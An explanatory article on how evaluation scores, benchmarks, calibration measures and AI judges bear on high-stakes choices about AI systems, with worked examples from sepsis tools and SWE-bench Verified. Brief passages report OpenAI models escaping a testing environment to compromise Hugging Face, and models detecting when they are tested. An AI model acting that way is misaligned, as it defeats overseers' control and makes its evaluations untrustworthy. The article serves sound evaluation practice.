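# Using evaluation scores in high-stakes decisions about AI systems

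## What evaluation scores are and which decisions rest on them

An evaluation score is a number that summarises how an AI system, or one of its outputs, did on a test. Developers publish scores when they release a model, outside firms and institutes run their own tests, and some products show a score beside every answer. Hospitals, banks, courts and AI companies use these numbers to choose systems, to approve or restrict them, and to decide whether to act on a particular answer. A decision is high-stakes when a mistake would cause serious harm that is hard to undo.

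### Metrics, benchmarks, composites and rankings

A metric is a rule that turns performance into a number. Accuracy, for example, is the share of answers that are right. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a metric for marking them. According to the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026), FrontierCode 2.0 consists of 132 tasks in real open-source software projects, and an AI's change passes if the project's maintainer would merge it. A composite score is one number that an evaluator computes from several metrics using an aggregation rule, such as the mean. The firm's own Intelligence Index is a weighted average over nine evaluations, in which FrontierCode counts for 15%. A ranking orders systems by score. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first on the index with 58 points and GPT-6 Astra second with 57.

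Rankings go out of date quickly, and each applies only to the score it is based on. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks the model first of 74 in November, with 65 points, but last of 73 for cost, at $26.54 per task. The research group Epoch AI publishes a capability index, which uses many benchmarks to estimate general ability on a single scale. GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. A hospital that takes a year to buy a system can expect the ranking it started from to be out of date by the time it signs the contract.

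Most readers are given a score with only the names of the model and the benchmark. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) traces the claim that GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH to its accuracy on the advanced-math part of MATH-500, one benchmark within Artificial Analysis's composite. Other parts of MATH, such as algebra and geometry, differ in difficulty, so readers can't assume that the 0.994 applies to them. The paper also collects about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had measured the same thing, their figures differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold about half the time. A decision-maker will therefore usually have one figure from one source, and a second measurement, if anyone made one, might well differ noticeably from it.

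### Scores for systems and scores for answers

A system-level score describes a whole system, and people use it to choose, approve or limit that system. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers and regulators consult such scores to judge whether a system is safe to deploy, and organisations that adopt AI consult them to judge whether it can take over particular tasks. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, includes business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how a procurement team at a financial firm might compare candidate models by business area, find that one is strong on IT management but weak on regulations and compliance, and commission further tests for the weak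 area only.

An output-level score applies to a single answer. The person who would act on that answer, such as a doctor with a possible diagnosis or an engineer with a change to merge, decides what to do with the answer. The score may be the system's own stated confidence, or it may come from an AI judge, a language model that grades the outputs of an AI system.

Choosing the wrong system affects more cases than accepting one wrong answer. Suppose a hospital reads 60,000 scans a year and buys the system with the higher benchmark score, but on the hospital's own patients that system misreads two more scans in every hundred than its rival would have. The purchase then causes 1,200 extra wrong readings a year. A radiologist who accepts one wrong reading harms one patient, who goes without treatment for a tumour or is treated for one that does not exist. The radiologist may later discover that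 mistake, but the hospital can discover its own only by comparing the two systems on its patients, which it has little reason to do once it has signed the contract.

In public services, the person harmed by a poor choice of AI system usually had no say in it. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of judges, who may consult AI risk assessments when they set bail. A judge who accepts a wrong assessment can keep someone in jail who would have come back to court, or release someone who goes on to do harm. A court system that adopts a poor tool repeats the error across defendants until somebody audits the tool. Legislators count on human oversight to catch such errors, but *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, notes that neither the EU's data protection law nor its AI Act deals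 adequately with people's tendency to defer to automated systems.

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models, use scores to decide whether to release a model and how much freedom to give it. A wrong decision can harm others outside the company. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models and data. For frontier developers, the output-level decision is often whether to let an AI agent take its next step, such as running a command, and an engineer or monitoring program may have seconds to make it.

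### Trust and reliance

A score changes a decision only when a person or a rule acts on it. Research on how people act on automation is older than modern AI, and much of it builds on *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See. *Trust in automation* defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, acting on what the system produces. The review connects the two using a model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow.

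Circumstances often prevent people from acting on their trust or distrust of a system. A nurse may trust a triage tool completely but not use it because the patient can't wait the minute it takes to open. A caseworker may distrust a fraud detector and still accept every flag it raises, because two hundred files are waiting and each override needs a written reason. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. *Trust Us* proposes a model in which people also weigh their trust against the risk they see before they form an intention to rely. A doctor whose opinion of a system stays the same may accept the appointment time it proposes but check the dose. A survey of how much users trust a system therefore cannot replace a count of how often they accept its outputs.

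Lee and See also distinguish three bases for trust in automation: performance (what it does, and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it, and whether the present use falls within their intent). An evaluation score is evidence about performance and doesn't by itself settle the other two. According to research that Lee and See review, trust with only one basis can be fragile. Trust also varies in how specific it is. One person may trust a system to summarize but not to do arithmetic, while another trusts it equally for everything. A reader who has only a composite score has little basis for trusting the system more on some tasks than on others.

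Whether reliance was right depends on the output as well as on the person:

| | The person accepts the output | The person rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **The output is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance: a good answer goes to waste |
| **The output is wrong** | Over-reliance. Automation bias is the tendency to end up here when one's own check would have done better | Appropriate rejection: the person catches the error |

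Romeo and Conti describe automation bias as favouring an automated recommendation over one's own judgement, even when better information contradicts the recommendation. It leads to errors of commission, where someone acts on wrong advice without checking it, and errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the system raised no alarm. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. They also describe under-reliance in paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the benefit of automation.

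How often people accept a system's recommendations does not show how well they rely on them. Schoeffer and colleagues give an example of ten yes-or-no recommendations, seven of them right. Someone who accepts all ten gets seven decisions right. Someone who accepts seven and overrides three may get all ten right, if the overrides fall on the three errors, or only four, if they fall on good recommendations. A reviewer who cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones but accepts 70% of them will be right 58% of the time on average, which is worse than the 70% they would get by accepting everything. Human review improves on the system only when the reviewer can tell good outputs from bad ones. An output-level score could help with that if it carries the right information.

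### The two meanings of calibration

People use the word "calibration" both for a property of a score and for a property of a person's trust. A score is calibrated when it matches the frequency of right answers. If 100 answers each have a calibrated score of 0.8, about 80 of them are right, though chance alone could easily move the count to 75 or 85. A person's trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds the system's capabilities and distrust when it falls short. Trust calibration means bringing trust into line with those capabilities. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out a similar ambiguity in the word "trustworthiness", which some authors use for an attribute of the system and others for what a person perceives.

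A calibrated score does not guarantee that people will trust a system's answers the right amount. For example, a doctor who reads a calibrated score of 0.8 as "almost certainly right" will trust the answers too much and accept about 20 wrong ones in every 100.

Suppose those 100 answers are all the system gave, so every answer has a score of 0.8. The score is still calibrated, but it is useless for deciding which answers to accept, because the 20 wrong answers have the same score as the 80 right ones. It lacks discrimination, which is how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. Good discrimination does not guarantee calibration either. Many modern machine-learning models discriminate better than their predecessors but are often worse calibrated, according to *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024).

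The most popular measure of how far a score is from being calibrated is the expected calibration error, or ECE. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) credits its common form to work by Naeini and colleagues from 2015. An evaluator sorts the answers into bins by score, compares the average score in each bin with the share of its answers that are right, and averages the gaps, with more weight for fuller bins:

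$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert a_b - s_b \rvert$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $B$ the number of bins, $n_b$ the number of answers in bin $b$, $a_b$ the share of them that are right and $s_b$ their average score. An invented example with 100 answers and three bins:

| Bin | Answers | Average score | Right answers | Share right | Gap | Gap × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
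| Low | 20 | 0.30 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Middle | 30 | 0.60 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| High | 50 | 0.90 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.02 + 0.00 + 0.10 = 0.12, so the score is off by 12 percentage points on average. Most of the error comes from the high bin, where the score is too optimistic and people are most likely to accept the answers, but the ECE alone doesn't show this.

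ECE also rewards uninformative scores. Of these 100 answers, 61 are right, so a tool that printed 0.61 beside every answer would have an ECE of zero, but its user couldn't tell the group that is 40% right from the group that is 70% right. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) reports that, on all previously known calibration measures, always stating the overall rate scores at least as well as giving honest, informative probabilities.

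A small change in scores can also cause a large change in ECE. Suppose a system always gets one question wrong and another right, and gives both a score of 0.5. Its ECE is zero. If the scores improve slightly, to 0.49 for the question it gets wrong and 0.51 for the one it gets right, the ECE without bins rises to 0.49. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) uses an example of this form to show that the measure is discontinuous. With bins, the ECE jumps only if a bin edge falls between the two scores. A buyer who receives an ECE from a vendor should therefore ask how the vendor drew the bins and request a measure of discrimination as well.

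### Where over-reliance enters

Over-reliance can enter a decision in two places: people may trust the system because of its score, and they may trust the score itself.

Suppose a clinic's staff stop checking a new diagnostic tool's answers because it scored 95% on a benchmark. The score may be accurate, but it doesn't justify their decision. The tool still got 5% of the test answers wrong, and it may perform worse on patients unlike those in the test.

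A clerk who uses the score from the three-bin example has a different problem. The clerk accepts every answer in the high bin, believing that 90% are right, and so expects five errors in 50 answers, but there are 15. The score is wrong, and the clerk had no reason to doubt it. A score is also an output, often of another AI system, so the reliance table applies to scores too, and a person can accept a wrong score or reject a right one. Spot checks of the tool's answers would help the clinic. To uncover the clerk's problem, someone would also have to record the score beside each answer and compare the scores with how often the answers were right.

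## Checking that the score measures what the decision turns on

The clinic and the clerk can check a tool's answers only after they start using it. Someone deciding whether to buy or approve a system usually has only test results, and must judge whether those results bear on the decision. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score the way the decision requires. Validity depends on how the score is used, so the same result may be good evidence that a model can pass an exam but poor evidence that it can advise patients.

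### Writing down the decision first

Before looking at any score, a decision-maker should write down what the decision is, whom it affects and which errors matter most. Every published score reflects someone's view of which errors matter, and a reader who has not formed their own view will tend to adopt that one without noticing.

Suppose a hospital wants a tool that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It tries two tools on 1,000 past hospital stays, 70 of which involved sepsis:

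| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases caught | 60 | 50 |
| Sepsis cases missed | 10 | 20 |
| False alarms | 200 | 60 |
| Accuracy | 79% | 92% |

Tool B is far more accurate than tool A, but a tool that never gave a warning would be more accurate than either, at 93%. Accuracy treats a false alarm and a missed case as equally bad. Choosing A over B catches ten more cases but adds 140 false alarms, so A is the better tool if missing a case is worse than 14 false alarms. Before seeing the results, clinicians can debate how many false alarms are as bad as one missed case. If they wait, they may settle on a number that favours the tool they already like.

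The hospital should also write down what counts as a case of sepsis, how early a warning must come to be useful, and how well staff detect it without any tool. The list of people affected should include those who never use the system, such as patients whose nurses are busy answering false alarms.

### The chain from a test score to a good result

Suppose now that a vendor's model scored 92% on a test of medical questions. To conclude that it will do well in a particular clinic, the buyer has to accept four claims:

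1. The test measures the ability that the clinic needs.
2. The test cases resemble the clinic's cases.
3. The result is still current.
4. The people who use the system will get the benefit that the test suggests.

Several small doubts can add up to a large one. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, models this for tests of AI agents, which often involve generated tasks, simulated users and automated marking. In the model, the validity of the whole is at most the product of the validity of the stages:

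$$V_{\text{total}} \le V_1 \times V_2 \times V_3$$

If the tasks lose 30% of the valid signal, the simulated users 20% and the marking 25%, at most 42% of the signal remains (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42). Caban calls the formula a heuristic, and could not put a number on the marking stage for any of the paper's five benchmark set-ups. A buyer should be suspicious of an argument in which every step is only "mostly fine", but shouldn't try to compute the product.

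### Whether the test measures the ability

Social scientists call a quantity that cannot be measured directly, such as "reasoning" or "safety", a construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks on whether a set of tests measures a construct. Tests of the same ability should agree with each other, so models that do well on one mathematics benchmark should tend to do well on others (convergent validity). They should also agree less closely with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If scores on a mathematics test follow scores on reading tests as closely as scores on other mathematics tests, the test may largely be measuring reading.

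Few benchmarks come with this kind of evidence. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched 46,114 papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences and had 29 experts examine the 445 that introduced a suitable language-model benchmark. About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what they claimed, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. These percentages are approximate, since agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52 (where 1 is perfect) on the 46 papers that were reviewed twice. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, including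 many of those in product announcements.

Bean and colleagues examine in detail GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics word problems that its creators present as a probe of informal reasoning. To solve a problem, a model must understand the text, reason about it and do the arithmetic. A wrong answer could come from a failure at any of these steps, and you can't tell which from the score alone. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid for grade-school mathematics, but want more clarity when people use it to make claims about logical reasoning. A school that wants a homework helper could therefore make some use of a GSM8K score, but an insurer that wants a model to reason about insurance claims would be relying on the doubtful assumption that the score also measures logical reasoning.

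A system can also pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Caban cites a study of ten popular agent benchmarks that found flawed tasks in seven. In one of them, agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks. This can happen when the right outcome is to leave a booking unchanged, such as when the customer's request breaks the airline's rules. Someone who took a score of 50% on that test to mean that an agent handles half of all requests would be badly wrong.

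Sometimes no available test covers the ability in question. Another study that Caban cites sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the capabilities that matter under the EU's AI Act. Hallucination, the tendency to make things up, accounted for 61.6% of the relevant coverage. No questions dealt with evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development, so scores on those benchmarks would give a regulator no evidence about these three capabilities.

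### Whether the test cases resemble the real ones

A benchmark includes only a sample of the possible test cases, often chosen because they were easy to get. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 12.3% of benchmarks relied entirely on readily available data sets and another 27% did so in part. Using convenient data can distort results in ways that are easy to overlook. For example, the AIME mathematics competition bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles the awkward numbers in an accountant's work.

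The best-documented example is an older kind of AI, a model that predicts sepsis from patients' records, which the health-records company Epic sold to hundreds of US hospitals. Its performance is usually given as an AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic's own fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021 by University of Michigan researchers, found an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalisations at their own health system. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms,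 according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

Epic disputed the study, but both figures may be correct. One of the researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, said that Epic "isn't wrong" and that the two sides differed over what sepsis is and when it begins. Epic's definition relied on billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. The researchers also excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened, which may be right but come too late to help. A hospital that had written down that it needed warnings before its doctors noticed sepsis would have seen that Epic's figure didn't measure this.

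Patients also differ between hospitals. In *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, Malcom describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, though those hospitals arguably needed it most. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC of the model's first version ranged from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83 across outside evaluations.

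Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* says it was trained locally, using a clinical consensus definition of sepsis. The new version does much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covered 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. It also found large differences between institutions and a low positive predictive value. The model raised many alerts, and only a small share of them were right.

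A tool with a high AUC can still give mostly false alerts because sepsis is uncommon. If 70 of 1,000 patients develop it, a tool that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the others will give 56 correct warnings and 93 false ones. The nurses' workload depends on how common sepsis is, which doesn't affect the AUC.

Some models do transfer well. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested a model from Duke Health in the emergency departments of another health system and found AUCs of 0.906 to 0.960 across sites. But a buyer can't tell from the developer's figure alone whether a model will transfer. Epic told the health-technology reporter Anuja Vaidya that it already advises customers to validate such models locally.

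### Whether the result is still current

A test that was sound at release may become uninformative as models improve and its questions spread online. SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard measure of how well AI writes software. It has 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. For each problem, a model receives the project's code and a description of a fault, and must produce a change that passes hidden tests. OpenAI published this version in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from the original benchmark and removed defective ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on it.

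Some of the hidden tests reject correct solutions. OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One problem's tests import a function by a name that the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails. Another problem's tests check whether three faults have been fixed, although the description mentions only one of them.

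The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI had picked because a model struggled with them, but that is still about 82 of the 500 problems. A model that solved every fair problem and none of those 82 would score about 84%. The best published score had already reached 80.9%, which left little room for real improvement.

The models' training data also contained test material, including some of the answers. This is called contamination. The problems and their solutions are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce details of some problems or solutions. Given only a problem's identifier, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix, including the line numbers. OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that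 the company considered almost impossible. Solving those 31 problems adds 6.2 percentage points to a model's score, slightly more than the best score had risen in the previous six months.

So one defect lowered scores and the other raised them, by amounts that differ between models and that nobody can subtract afterwards. OpenAI had a stake because its models compete on this benchmark, but its evidence counts against its own model as well as its rivals'. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

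Contamination can happen without dishonesty. Bean and colleagues point out that when many developers work to improve on the same benchmark, they keep the techniques that suit it, and scores can rise faster than the ability it is meant to measure, even if no question leaks. Some developers also game tests deliberately, and some models detect when they are being tested. Private questions reduce the risk but make it harder for outsiders to check the test.

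A score can also go out of date when a vendor updates the model behind a product without changing the product's name. The software around the model also affects scores. Epoch AI notes that it significantly upgraded its set-up for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, so results from before and after that date may differ for reasons unrelated to the model.

### Whether people using the system get the same benefit

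Most benchmarks test a model alone, but in many high-stakes uses a person asks the questions and acts on the answers. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how much difference this makes in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers then asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine themselves in a scenario, choose a course of action and name the conditions they had considered. They randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or, in the control group, anything they would normally use at home.

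The models did very well when they received the whole scenario directly:

| A relevant condition appeared in | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| the model's answer, working alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| the conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| the participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people using a language model. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, which was no better than the control group.

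The middle row of the table helps to explain the loss. People often left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct ones. Small differences in wording also mattered. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar terms, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

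Tests without real users would not have revealed the problem. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario in which fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. They also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named relevant conditions 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they struggled with different scenarios. Caban cites similar evidence from customer service, where an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. That study also involved real users, and speakers of African American Vernacular English had worse results than speakers of Standard American English. A buyer whose customers mostly speak African American Vernacular English would not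 see this gap in an average over all users.

The trial is limited because its participants were not ill or frightened, and because the researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, with models that are now far behind the best. Newer models may ask better questions and explain themselves more clearly. Bean and colleagues expect them to score higher on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether real users will benefit. The low figures therefore shouldn't be read as estimates for a current product. The method still applies, because finding out whether people do better with a system requires comparing people who have it with people who don't.

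### What an average says about consistency

Even a valid, current score is usually an average, and an average doesn't show whether a system fails on the same cases every time. Suppose two systems both score 90% on 100 questions. The first always gets the same 90 right and the other 10 wrong. The second has a 90% chance of getting each question right on each attempt. If each system answers every question four times, the first will be right all four times on 90 questions, and the second on about 66 (0.9⁴ = 0.656).

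The better system depends on the use. A buyer who can identify the ten questions the first system gets wrong can send similar cases to a person. The second system can fail on any question, but asking it three times and taking the majority answer would raise its accuracy to about 97%. Repetition would not help the first system. Without repetition, the second system would complete a task that needs 20 correct steps in a row about 12% of the time.

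*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each with an original and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8%, and the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

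Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the exam concentrates on known weak spots and its scores don't show how often models fail on easy questions in general. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which matters much more to someone buying a system to read forms or scans than to someone who will only give it text. The drop from about 97% to 86% gives either buyer a reason to request results from repeated runs.

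### The case for using imperfect benchmarks

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has written a book about benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied why they have driven progress despite their defects. In 1987, a US defence research agency's speech-recognition benchmark showed that the most advanced AI could not beat simple statistical methods, which helped bring on a long decline in interest and funding. In 2012, a neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, and researchers turned to the approach that underlies today's models.

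In both cases the benchmark only had to show which method was better. A test can do that even if many of its answers are wrong or its pictures are unlike those in real use, as long as the defects affect all methods about equally. A hospital also has to know how often a system will be wrong on its own patients, and the same defects matter a great deal for that estimate. Contamination undermines even comparisons, because some models have seen more of the test than others.

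Benchmarks are therefore easiest to justify for drawing up a shortlist. A model that does badly on a fair test of drug doses is unlikely to give good advice about them, so a buyer can drop it without running a trial. A high score justifies further testing. Even OpenAI says SWE-bench Verified gave a strong signal of progress after its release. The company now recommends another public benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in which it found some contamination, but less than in SWE-bench Verified.

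### Questions for whoever supplies a score

A buyer or reviewer can put these questions to a vendor, a developer or their own technical staff:

1. **What exactly did the test count as a right answer?** Ask for the written definition and compare it with your own. If the system gives warnings, ask how early a warning had to come.
2. **What would a system score if it did nothing, guessed, or always gave the commonest answer?** A result of 50% means little if doing nothing earns 38%.
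3. **Where did the test cases come from, and which kinds of case did you leave out?** Ask for results by site and by group of users, including the worst result.
4. **Who ran the test, when, and on which version?** The answer should cover the model, its settings and the software around it. Ask whether the product on sale is the same, and whether the supplier will repeat the test after an update.
5. **Could the model have seen the questions or answers in training?** "We filtered our training data" is weaker evidence than a good result on new, unpublished questions.
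6. **How was each answer marked, and who checked the marking?** Hidden tests can reject good work, and AI judges make mistakes of their own.
7. **How often does the system get the same case right every time, including when someone rewords it?** If nobody has run the test more than once, the supplier doesn't know.
8. **Has anyone tested the system with people like our staff or customers, against a group without it?** If the supplier offers simulated users instead, ask what shows that they behave like real ones.
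9. **Can we see 20 of the failures?** Reading them often shows whether the errors are the ones on your list, and whether a person would notice them in time.
10. **Can we run the system on our own cases before we commit?** Even 200 past cases with known outcomes are useful. A tool that is really right 80% of the time will usually score between 74% and 86% on them, which is enough to cast serious doubt on a vendor's figure of 95%.

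## Checking scores given by an AI judge

Suppliers often use another AI model, called an AI judge, to grade their systems' test answers. An evaluator writes a rubric, which lists what a good answer must do, and puts it in a prompt with the question and the answer. The judge returns a grade, usually with a short explanation. The evaluator runs the judge on every answer in the test and averages the grades. If the grades are pass or fail, the average is the pass rate. If the judge instead picks the better of two systems' answers, the share of comparisons a system wins is its win rate.

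In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested a typical rubric. The judge rates each of two answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. It then states which answer is better, but this verdict does not have to follow from the ratings.

AI judges are popular because they are cheap. The best low-cost set-up in Soumik's tests cost about $0.001 per comparison. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), human reviewers needed roughly 80 to 170 hours to review 1,000 conversations, each with ten possible responses. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, cite hundreds of documented cases of companies using AI judges in their products' evaluation systems.

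### What sways a judge

Soumik and Norman and colleagues happened to test five of the same judges:

| Judge | Preference for formatting | Preference for padding | Order bias | Picked the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.002 | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.125 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 | 0.008 | 82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.057 | 66% |
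| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 | 0.045 | 67% |

The first two columns of numbers come from Soumik, who gave the judges pairs of answers that deserved a tie. In one set, both answers had the same content, but one was plain prose and the other had formatting such as headings and lists. The figure is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the formatted answer, minus the share in which it chose the plain one. Four of the five judges strongly favoured formatting. This might be reasonable if formatting made the answers easier to read, so Soumik asked two people to compare 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

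Soumik found that three judges favoured answers padded to nearly three times their original length, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly disfavoured them. Norman and colleagues, however, found almost no link between length and verdict in any of 21 judges, including those three. They used ordinary answers, in which extra length often brings extra content, whereas Soumik lengthened the answers on purpose. A developer who tunes a model to score well with a judge is closer to Soumik's case.

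Order bias is a judge's tendency to favour whichever answer comes first or second. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, so with an unbiased judge each position would win half the time. The figure in the table is the distance from one half. The worst of their 21 judges, Qwen 3 8B, was off by 0.192, so one position won about 69% of the time. Soumik found hardly any order bias, even in Gemini 2.5 Flash, but tested for it with two identical answers, which a judge can easily call a tie. The usual remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts differ.

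Repeating the test with the answers in the same order will not reveal this bias, because a judge that always picked the first answer would give the same verdicts each time. When Norman and colleagues reran Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both gave nearly the same verdicts as before, with a reliability above 0.95.

The last column shows how often each judge picked the objectively correct answer on JudgeBench, a set of 350 comparisons in subjects such as mathematics and coding. GPT-4o, the judge least swayed by formatting, did little better than guessing, which would be right about half the time. Newer models do much better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both from February 2026, were right 96% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 at matching human preferences in conversation but twentieth on JudgeBench, so buyers need to test a judge on their own kind of task.

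Judges may also favour models from their own family, such as other models by the same developer. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that this is hard to measure, since a judge may score its own family's answers higher simply because they are better. After controlling for quality, *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges tended to give higher scores to other models in their families. Judges favoured their own answers less consistently, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, looked at 7,489 decisions by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The judges were modestly less likely to call an answer unacceptable if it came from their own family, after adjusting for each judge's strictness and each model's quality.

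A modest effect can still decide a close ranking or move a model across a safety threshold. Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, propose treating grades from a judge in the same model family as self-assessment. A buyer can at least ask for a second set of grades from another developer's model.

### Why "85% agreement" can mean little

Suppliers often support a judge with the percentage of cases in which it agrees with people. When most answers are good, a judge that passes everything will score well on this measure, much like the sepsis tool that never gave a warning but was 93% accurate. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

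$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases in which the two raters gave the same grade, and $p_e$ is the share in which they would match by luck alone. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose an expert and a judge each pass 80% of answers and agree on 84% of them. By chance they would agree on 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so kappa is 0.16 / 0.32, or 0.5.

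On MT-Bench, a widely used set of human preferences, Norman and colleagues found that 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48. Chance agreement probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the 85% excludes comparisons that people had called a tie. This exclusion is a second reason to ask how a supplier calculated an agreement figure.

Cohen's kappa suits two fixed raters who sort answers into categories. Krippendorff's alpha, which has a similar scale, also handles more than two raters, missing ratings and graded scores. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 did not report any chance-corrected measure of agreement.

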